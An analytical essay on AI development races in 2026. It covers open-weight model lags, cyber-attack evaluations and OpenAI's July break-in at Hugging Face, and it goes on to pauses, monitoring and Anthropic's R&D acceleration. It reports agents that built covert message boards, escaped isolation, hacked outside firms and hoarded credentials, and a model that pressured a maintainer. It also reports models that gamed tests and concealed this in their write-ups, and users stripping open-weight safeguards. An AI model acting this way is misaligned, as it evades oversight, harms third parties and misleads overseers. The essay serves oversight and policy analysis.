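| Overall ability (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days at release, 93 on 3 December |
| Overall ability (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days at release, 177 on 3 December |
| Cyber index (Lee and Barry) | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models of the time | 6–7 months |
| 70 short cyber tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
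| Simulated network attack (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The comparison depends a good deal on the test. Kimi K3.1 Pro equals Fable 5.1 on Raschka's index, but Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that it scored two points higher on another. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare their models for a public test, so the private figure is probably closer to the truth.

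All these lags are counted from a closed model's release, so they describe the race to deploy. Raschka points out that the leading labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic's staff, for instance, were using Mythos Preview 15 weeks before Fable 5 was released to the public. If that early version was about as good as Fable 5, Amazon published Ergo 280 days, not 175, after Anthropic had a comparable model.

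### One capability, from staff use to free download

AISI's test "The Last Ones" shows when models acquired a single dangerous capability. The test is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, and it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff begin using an early version of Mythos Preview |
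| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model, for selected partners only |
| April | Mythos Preview completes the attack in 3 of 10 attempts |
| April | OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which has safeguards in its public version, completes it in 2 of 10 |
| 16 July | Moonshot offers Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, through its own service |
| 23 July | Government testers report that Kimi K3 completed the attack in 1 of 10 attempts |
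| 27 July | Moonshot's deadline for publishing Kimi K3's weights |

The Decoder reported the April scores. The July result comes from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). TechInformed confirmed that Moonshot later published the weights.

Four closed models had completed the attack before Kimi K3, making it at best the fifth to do so. But it was apparently the first model with this capability that anyone could use without restrictions, and this came about 16 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

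Kimi K3's match was only partial, since it completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. Ten attempts is a small sample. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has about a 15% chance of completing no more than one attempt in ten, so the number of completed attacks alone cannot distinguish Kimi K3 from April's Mythos Preview. But by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI, and luck is very unlikely to explain that difference. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice. The best closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

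The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards, though, which an ordinary customer cannot do. A criminal might get more help from Kimi K3, which attempted the attacks with its safeguards on, than from the public version of a stronger closed model.

Open-weight models have not matched the newest capability of this kind. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a better-defended network with no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's two models broke into it in every completed run, and AISI reports no success by any other model. If the lag of four to seven months held, an open-weight model would do the same by about July 2027. But AISI warns that the lag it measured does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the latest jumps in capability.

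### Why one willing developer is enough

If five developers can each train a dangerous capability, and each has a 20% chance of publishing the weights, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. With ten developers it is 89%. These numbers are invented and assume that the developers decide independently, but they show why the caution of most developers gives little protection when a single release gives everyone access.

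Slow training hardly matters in the race to offer a capability without restrictions. In the earlier two-lab example, a careless lab had to make up any lag in training with the time it saved before release. An open-weight developer only has to finish before the leaders lift their restrictions, and it has longer to do so when the leaders are more cautious. If they never lift them, it can beat them however far behind it is in training. This race therefore strongly favours careless developers, even when the race to train does not.

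The Chinese developers have taken some care, even though they publish their models. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training data. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the published model solved 81% of tasks, and a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, so the cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the same tasks. Anyone who downloaded DeepSeek's model instead could therefore recover about half of the performance that Moonshot's cuts had removed.

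Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August while vetted security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reported that a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, said they knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds. The delay was short compared with the months for which Anthropic restricted its models' hacking ability.

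### Safeguards that users can remove

Even a careful open-weight developer gets little from most of the safety work done at release. Classifiers, monitoring and bans on abusive users all depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. A model trained to refuse harmful requests keeps that training after its weights are published, but AISI notes that people with the weights can often undo it easily. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, and the testers got past this by asking again. CAISI concluded from its tests of GLM-5.2 that users who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are.

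GLM-5.2 had few safeguards to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported a test by the non-profit SaferAI in which the model refused none of the tasks involving cyberattacks or potentially dangerous biology. Since a determined attacker could have removed stronger safeguards anyway, a developer that skips them saves time and gives up only modest protection. The lasting measures are weakening the dangerous ability itself, as Moonshot's data cuts did slightly, and not publishing the weights.

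Developers also can't repair a model's published weights once people have copied them. When researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards in June, Anthropic could switch the model off and train a better classifier. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 came under scrutiny in August for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot could improve its next model, but it could not correct or recall the copies already downloaded.

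Those copies can also become more capable. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* (2026) describes the new model as Kimi K3 with far more RL and other late-stage training. This training raised the exploitation score from 33.3% to 81% in about three months, despite the data cuts. Few outsiders could afford to do the same with a model of nearly three trillion parameters, but a rich company or a government could. A test on the day of publication may therefore understate what the weights will eventually make possible.

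### Misuse, and the time to prepare for it

Of the dangers considered so far, misuse by outsiders depends most on release, because outsiders cannot misuse an unreleased model unless they steal its weights.

Attackers have already used open-source AI agents in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government, according to research by the security company Dream cited in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could work out how to attack Firefox from security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet delivered to users. That is a serious problem for anyone who updates software slowly, but it is still far from a catastrophe. Kimi K3's success in "The Last Ones", which has no active defenders, also doesn't show that it could break into a well-protected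 company.

Defenders can use the same weights. Baptista and Chen reported that the AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in July to defend itself against the OpenAI agents that had broken into its systems. Z.ai argues that small security teams and volunteer programmers need advanced tools as much as the large organisations with access to Mythos do. Open weights also let a hospital or bank keep its data on its own machines, and they let researchers study a model's internal workings, which some safety research requires. Open-weight models can be cheaper to run, too. AISI estimates that one long run on its simulated networks costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the Claude models they resemble.

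Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that rapid progress in open-weight models has overtaken the question of whether to restrict Mythos. This is right if the aim was to keep the ability from attackers permanently. But AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers have similar tools. Measured by "The Last Ones", the partners who got Mythos Preview on 7 April had 16 weeks to prepare. They would have had none if Anthropic had published the weights that day, so in this case the leader's care made a difference even though another developer later released a model with similar ability.

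Defenders benefit only from the part of the lag in which they have access to the model. Until the first partners got Mythos Preview, nobody outside Anthropic could use it to repair anything. Fixes also have to reach users. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of critical flaws disclosed in October 2026 that strained the people who respond to cyberattacks, although he takes their extra work as a sign that the system is functioning.

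A lag of a few months between closed and open models would probably help much less against biological weapons. A software company can repair a flaw within days, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer. If an open-weight model ever gave real help with making a dangerous pathogen, it might do so long before any defence was ready.

### Distillation, or how a release helps rivals train

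Open-weight developers may owe part of their speed to the leaders' releases. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The weaker model learns to imitate solutions that took the stronger one much more computing power to learn. The developer therefore usually has to wait until the stronger model is available outside the company that trained it.

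Suppose a follower would need eight months to match a leader's new model on its own, but only three months once it can distil the released model. If the leader releases the model as soon as training ends, the follower is three months behind. If the leader first spends three months on release tests, the follower is six months behind, and if the leader never releases the model, eight. These numbers are invented, but they show how safety work between training and release can protect a leader's advantage in the race to train, while a leader that skips this work helps its rivals catch up sooner.

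Withholding a model doesn't prevent distillation if a second leader immediately releases an equally strong one, because the follower can distil that one instead. Withholding also costs the leader revenue. Distillation could also weaken a leader's motive to race, since labs in Gan's model slow down when shared findings prevent anyone from getting ahead.

In September 2026 the US government accused Chinese companies of distilling American models. Distillation may well explain part of their speed, but the narrow gap could have other causes. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3.1 Pro's gains to its own large-scale RL. Constantin notes that in July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. If Moonshot did use them, computing power explains part of its progress too.

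The history of "The Last Ones" also suggests that distilling the leading model was not essential. Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public, yet Kimi K3 completed the same attack within four months. This evidence is weak, because Moonshot could have distilled general programming skill from other public models, including GPT-5.5. If distillation explains most of the followers' speed, the leaders could lengthen the lag by releasing later or by detecting bulk copying. If it explains little, delaying a release will do little to slow the followers' training and will mainly give defenders extra months.

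## OpenAI, July to October 2026: a break-in during testing and two pauses in training

A model that acts on its own can do damage before outsiders have the access they would need to misuse it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to Internal Model 1 (IM1), a research model that the company never intended to release. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks. It paused again in September, after another research model reached the internet from a closed training environment.

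| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first note for other agents on a shared internal server |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices the notes and forbidden internet access |
| 4–8 July | The agents' activity crashes the server, and OpenAI rebuilds it and restarts its cybersecurity tests |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
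| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in RL and keeps its largest planned run on hold |
| 20 September | A research model reaches an outside chatbot during training |
| 25 September | OpenAI announces a second pause |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes RL and internal use of its strongest models |

### A warning six weeks earlier

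In May and June, OpenAI began RL runs for several research models, including IM1. In many training tasks, OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. But agents began leaving notes for one another on a shared internal server, and two weeks later one of them used the same server to reach the internet. The agents shared these discoveries too, so many of them could use a weakness that one had found.

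A team at OpenAI had noticed the notes and the internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the server crash in July did not know about the message board. Their security team blocked one known weakness and rebuilt the server, which happened to delete the notes. OpenAI then restarted its tests. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

The test that led to the break-in, ExploitGym, requires agents to exploit flaws in software and retrieve a hidden answer as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some tasks may have no solution. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Stuck agents rarely gave up, and some began to look for answers on other companies' computers.

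Inside Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data and login details. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, repeated part of the attack and copied private test data into a public dataset. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the agents also hacked four other services. They then returned to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster on 19 July, the day OpenAI began to investigate. That was eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face and 68 days after the first note.

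Most of the agents already had the right answers. Many kept attacking because they wrongly concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had found those answers, so the extra break-ins did not raise their scores. This was cheating on a test, not an attempt to take power. Still, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered passwords and access for the whole group, while others refused to take part. Gathering access because it may be useful later resembles the loss-of-control scenario that Stix and colleagues describe much more than looking up an answer does.

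OpenAI found that agents probed its systems and communicated without permission increasingly often during a training run that contributed to IM1. The training also reinforced some of the cheating. OODA Loop's *What Happened*, a critic's account, stresses that the models built their message board during training, when OpenAI did not have the excuse of a cybersecurity test. The trouble did begin in training, but the test made it worse because it combined weakened safeguards with tasks that the agents could not solve and had no safe way to abandon.

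No safety work between training and release could have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI had no plans to release IM1. OpenAI also gained little in either race by restarting the tests so quickly. IM1 already existed, so testing it two weeks later would not have delayed the capability, and no launch of IM1 depended on the results. A thorough response to the warning in May would have delayed OpenAI more, since it would probably have had to interrupt its RL runs.

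### One pause in summer and another in September

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped its strongest models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then decided case by case what could resume. It also locked away IM1's weights. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI would also slow Astra's development and had paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules.

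The two-week pause covered RL on the newest models OpenAI meant to release. The company used the time to attack its own research systems in search of weaknesses, and moved staff to security and alignment. It kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer, while it gathered evidence from smaller runs about how the models behaved. According to Forlini, this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns, and work on customer products continued.

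The break-in was only one reason for the pause. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to it. Astra had taken no part in the attack, but because it might be rated "critical", the Preparedness Framework required safeguards during its development. It is hard to say how much of the delay resulted from the break-in and how much from Astra being a more dangerous model.

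OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Before July, other AI models had checked the written reasoning of agents in many of its large RL runs and in most of its staff's coding sessions, but not in the tests that led to the break-in. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all RL and all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools. Simple detectors continuously inspect the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the run.

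On 20 September, an internal research model that was trying to answer a research question found a gap in the restrictions on its training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

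OpenAI announced on 25 September that it had suspended training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It abandoned the training run and planned to start a new one with more alignment training. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that the old run had already penalised this kind of escape, and that ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services stayed available throughout. The pause therefore slowed OpenAI in the race to train without taking any product off the market. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* quoted the company as expecting to "hit pause" again.

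### What changed before training resumed

OpenAI resumed RL and internal use of its strongest models on 1 October, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*. It is less clear whether or when its largest planned run resumed. OpenAI still had that run on hold on 26 August, and the report of the restart does not mention it. If the run also resumed on 1 October, the hold had lasted at least 44 days, or about ten weeks if it began when OpenAI discovered the break-in.

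OpenAI's strongest models now train offline. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) described the change as a response to the series of incidents. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, explains that the company built an offline training environment and used its strongest models to attack the barriers around it. Those models found ways out of reinforced virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been separate. This is evidence that the testing was serious and that isolation alone is not a safe defence against models this capable.

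华尔街见闻 reported in October that two outside evaluators, METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had also found several new flaws in OpenAI's internal systems. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity involving its agents.

By November, OpenAI's monitoring would automatically stop a training job if a model reached the internet, and staff could halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to 日本時事新聞. In September, stopping a run had taken them two and a half hours.

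OpenAI wants safety documentation before a frontier RL run continues. It models this documentation on the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration for now, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misaligned behaviour. Such a requirement might have helped in May, since a team that had to justify continuing IM1's training would have had to explain the notes on the server.

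### Similar failures at four developers

Anthropic, Meta and Google have all disclosed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests:

- **Anthropic** went back over more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three cases, according to 北京商报. An outside testing partner had set up the network isolation incorrectly. Two of the affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. The company had disclosed a fourth case by 9 September. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concluded that the models, which had been told they were in a simulation, discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.
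- **Meta** disclosed that a model under development had hacked an outside system, again after an independent testing company had made a configuration error, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).
- **Google** confirmed a similar case, which The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

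These companies have different reputations for care, and Anthropic had just kept a dangerous model from the public for months. But OpenAI and Anthropic both relied on isolation to contain models with strong hacking skills, and neither was watching these tests closely enough to stop them when the isolation failed. OpenAI discovered its break-in eight days late, and Anthropic found three of its cases only by searching old records. These details fit a failure of monitoring better than the view that care makes no difference at this stage because any sufficiently capable model will eventually get out.

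Other evidence from OpenAI suggests that care would have helped. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face, about nine days earlier than the alert it received. This estimate is somewhat flattering, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that keeping close track of agents' logs is "101 of agent monitoring", so at least the idea did not require hindsight.

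When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and control software that it uses for ChatGPT, the model's tendency to attack the surrounding systems fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI had therefore already built effective safeguards for its public products but left them out of the original test. Testers who need to remove safeguards to measure a dangerous skill can still use monitoring, which does not make the model less capable.

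Isolation would still be necessary even if the safeguards reduced attacks a hundredfold. Suppose an unprotected agent attacks the surrounding systems in 2% of tasks, a figure invented for this example. In a test of 898 tasks, that would mean about 18 attacks. With the safeguards, the expected number falls to 0.18, which leaves about a 16% chance of at least one attack each time the company runs the test.

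The July and September incidents also suggest that care matters. OpenAI took eight days to notice the break-in at Hugging Face, but only 15 minutes to notice the escape in September, after it had extended its monitoring. The incidents were different, so the extra monitoring may not explain the faster detection, and the failed shutdown shows that a developer can notice a problem and still fail to stop it.

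The evidence on Anthropic's models is more mixed. The UK's AISI ran another test in July, with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. During the test, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. When AISI later replayed the situation, newer Claude models attacked less often. They also stated more often that they were being tested, so better training may explain only part of the improvement.

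A company's reputation can be a poor guide to how carefully it trains its models, because reputation depends mostly on how the company handles releases, which are what the public sees. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) noted that Anthropic had once agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, but weakened that commitment in February. OpenAI had cut its release tests from months to days, but it had a written rule that called for safeguards during development, and it slowed Astra when the rule applied.

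The number of incidents a company discloses is not a good measure either. Anthropic knows about three of its cases because it searched 141,000 records, and a company that never searched would have fewer to disclose.

### What care in training costs

OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 20 days in total: 14 in the summer, and six between the announcement of the second pause on 25 September and the restart. The total is 25 days if the second pause is counted from the day of the escape, as in OpenAI's November account. Both figures are only rough measures of the time OpenAI lost, because some work was on hold for longer and other work continued. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that a significant number of research jobs involving Astra or cybersecurity were still waiting for better security. The work that continued took over most of the chips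 freed by the restrictions on Astra. Based on figures in The Next Web's earlier report, at most about 9% of the chips originally assigned to Astra-class models could have been idle.

Monitoring is a continuing cost. OpenAI's estimate of roughly 20% covers only the computing power that the monitored models use to produce their output, and it varies a lot between jobs. An illustration shows what this could mean for the speed of research:

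1. Assume that all of a lab's research compute carries the 20% overhead. For every 100 units of research, the lab needs 120 units of compute.
2. With a fixed supply of chips, the lab can then do 100/120 of the research computing it did before, or about 83%.
3. Assume, as in Gan's model, that progress rises with the square root of compute. The square root of 0.83 is about 0.91, so research slows by about 9%.
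4. Work that would have taken 12 months now takes 12/0.91, or about 13.1 months.

The first assumption is too pessimistic for most labs. OpenAI's 20% applies only to a model's output, not to the work of adjusting its weights, and pretraining produces no actions to monitor. The next table changes the assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption | Time for 12 months' work |
|---|---|
| All research compute carries the overhead | 13.1 months |
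| Half of it does | 12.6 months |
| A quarter of it does | 12.3 months |
| All of it does, and all research also stops for 20 days | 13.8 months |
| All of it does, and progress rises in direct proportion to compute | 14.4 months |
| All of it does, and compute doubles every six months | 12.8 months |

With 20% more compute, a lab that monitors everything can keep pace with an equally able rival that monitors nothing. Differences in compute between developers can easily be larger than that, so monitoring doesn't necessarily determine who trains first.

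The cost of offline training is harder to estimate. OpenAI had to build substitutes for online services that its models had used, which is mostly a one-time expense. Models may also learn less from an artificial environment than from the real internet, which would be a lasting disadvantage, but OpenAI has not published a figure for this. Experts told Forlini that the computing for the investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, at most 1.5% of the cost of a $1 billion training run.

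### Where OpenAI stood afterwards

OpenAI was still at the frontier in the two months after the restart. Its *Safety* news page lists an update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 7 October, a system card for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October and the release of GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the overall ranking in November, but OpenAI's two Astra models were the only ones AISI reported as breaking into its hardest simulated network.

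So the pauses did not push OpenAI out of the leading group, though they may have slowed it down. Because Astra already existed in August, a delay to RL in August and September would mainly affect later models. Nobody outside the company knows how strong those models would have been by December without the pauses.

At least one of OpenAI's rivals also slowed down. According to 北京商报, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability after its own incidents, froze the settings of some RL environments and paused non-essential training. In a race, only the difference between developers' delays matters, so if Anthropic lost 15 days while OpenAI lost 20, OpenAI lost only five days relative to Anthropic. TechSpot reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had supported Amodei's call for slower development, which suggests that he did not expect OpenAI to slow down alone.

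### Carelessness now saves time in training too

The releases between 2022 and 2025 suggested that cutting corners mainly let developers release models sooner. For the most capable models of 2026, it can also let developers train them a month or two sooner.

In the earlier example with two equally able labs, the careless lab saved half a month in training and had a 57% chance of training first. If it instead saves the 1.8 months that full monitoring and 20 days of pauses would add to a year's work, that chance rises to 73%. If it also saves 3.5 months after training, as before, its chance of releasing first is 96%. Carelessness still helps more in the race to deploy, where it adds 46 percentage points to an even chance, but it now adds 23 points in the race to train, up from 7.

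These figures compare a lab that takes every training-side precaution with one that takes none. The gap between real developers is smaller, since several tightened their controls in the same months.

A delay in training can also build up over successive models. With a fixed supply of chips, a lab that monitored everything would be about 3.4 months behind after three years. If its compute doubled every six months, as in Gan's model, the delay would level off at about seven weeks. A lab that spends three months testing each finished model does not fall further behind with every release unless the tests delay its next training run.

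However, the precautions missing in July would have slowed OpenAI very little. Assuming that cybersecurity tests use 2% of a lab's research compute, monitoring only those tests would delay a year's work by less than a day. Checking that a test is really offline would add little to that delay. Competition is therefore a weak explanation for these failures. OpenAI's account of warnings that did not reach the right people suggests that the company had underestimated what its models could do.

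Competition could have more influence on the precautions that cause longer delays. In the illustration, monitoring all research delays a developer by about 35 days a year, while OpenAI's pauses lasted about 20 days. A developer that cared only about speed might skip most of the monitoring and accept one accident like OpenAI's a year.

The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* called commercial pressure the real test of whether a company keeps to its own safety rules. OpenAI twice chose to stop training despite that pressure. A less careful developer might restart a failed run the same day. An accident would then slow that developer down only if the damage reached its own systems, its customers left or a government made it stop.

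## Unreleased models that help build their successors

When OpenAI ended its second pause on 1 October 2026, its staff could again use its strongest models. AI companies use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyse results, so an unreleased model may still speed up work on the next one. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* argues that the first company to automate AI research could gain a decisive advantage, which gives companies a strong incentive to remove people from the process.

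Staff can still use a finished model for research when safety work delays only its release. If safety work delays internal use, they have to work without the model in the meantime, so its successor takes longer to build.

### What a head start in internal use is worth

Suppose two labs finish training the same model on the same day, and using it doubles the speed of their research. One lab starts using it at once, while the other tests it for three months first.

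1. In those three months, the lab that uses the model makes six months' worth of ordinary progress and the other makes three. The lead is three months' worth of ordinary progress.
2. Both labs then work at double speed, so the lead stays the same size, but the lab that waited can now cover that distance in a month and a half.
3. If the next model takes 12 months' worth of ordinary progress, the labs finish it after 6 months and 7.5 months.

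The three-month wait therefore delays the next model by a month and a half. In general, the delay is the wait multiplied by (1 − old speed/new speed), so it is always shorter than the wait.

The lead grows if this repeats. Suppose the next model doubles research speed again, the careful lab again waits three months before using it, and the model after that also takes 12 months of ordinary progress. The careful lab then finishes three months behind its rival, which at four times the ordinary speed is a year of ordinary progress.

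This example overstates in one respect how much a lab loses by waiting, because a lab can still use its previous model while it tests a new one. The last row of the table accounts for this. A speed of 1 means research without AI help. The final column assumes that luck varies as much as in the earlier two-lab example, with a standard deviation of three months.

| Speed during the wait | Speed with the new model | Lead in ordinary progress | Lead on the next model | Chance of training it first |
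|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.9 months | 0.7 months | 0.59 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 months | 1.5 months | 0.69 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 months | 2 months | 0.75 |
| 1.6 | 2 | 1.2 months | 0.6 months | 0.58 |

By this calculation, Anthropic's one-day test of Claude Mythos Preview delayed the model's successor by at most half a day. The public waited 15 weeks for a comparable model, but this wait caused no such delay because Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview throughout.

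### How much faster Anthropic's research has become

The best evidence on how much AI development has actually sped up comes from Anthropic. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

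Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's estimate, which uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, perhaps because the index had underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

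METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If so, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before even without the recent help from AI, which makes its research roughly 1.7 times as fast. That speedup comes from AI as a whole, so having the newest model a few months early must add less.

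Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. Outsiders will find this hard to check because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment for the work, but acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises a company's redactions.

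Anthropic justified the redactions by saying that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". The concern is reasonable in a race to train, but the redactions weaken the remedy that Fudenberg and Koh suggest, in which outside evaluators let rivals see each other's progress. METR could publish its estimate of Anthropic's speed but not much of the evidence that might convince a rival.

### Anthropic's own threshold

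Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains its two conditions. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Automated research, rather than more compute or other inputs, must also be a plausible cause.

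Anthropic's public position changed within three months:

- **August 2026:** Its public risk report described AI as speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. From one of the indicators in the private version, METR calculated a figure of 1.97.
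- **Early November:** In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- **9 November:** Its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 stated that this model did not meet the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain.
- **10 November:** It told investors that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

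*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), which quotes the November documents, points out that the last two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's direction. The August report is harder to defend. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

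A speed-up of 1.97 is no safer than one of 2, but a company that judges its own position on private evidence can easily round down to put off reaching a threshold. It may also have a commercial reason to do so. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as Anthropic's statement that AI that improves AI is the core of its business plan, and its warning that rivals will beat it if it fails to achieve this.

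### What AI cannot yet do alone

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe Epoch AI's test of whether AI could make a research discovery without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had to invent a new method for the later stages of training. Epoch AI compared their work with a recent method devised by people, in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced that method. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

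Neither model's method came close to matching the human one. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also made training much slower. After Owen and Bye adjusted for this, the figure was 15%, and even that seemed to come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a good score, although their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up left out its own repeats.

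The human paper was probably in the newer models' training data, so the task tested whether they could implement a known idea. GPT-6 Astra did best, partly copying the human method without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried the method but abandoned it after several experiments failed. Neither model matched the original result.

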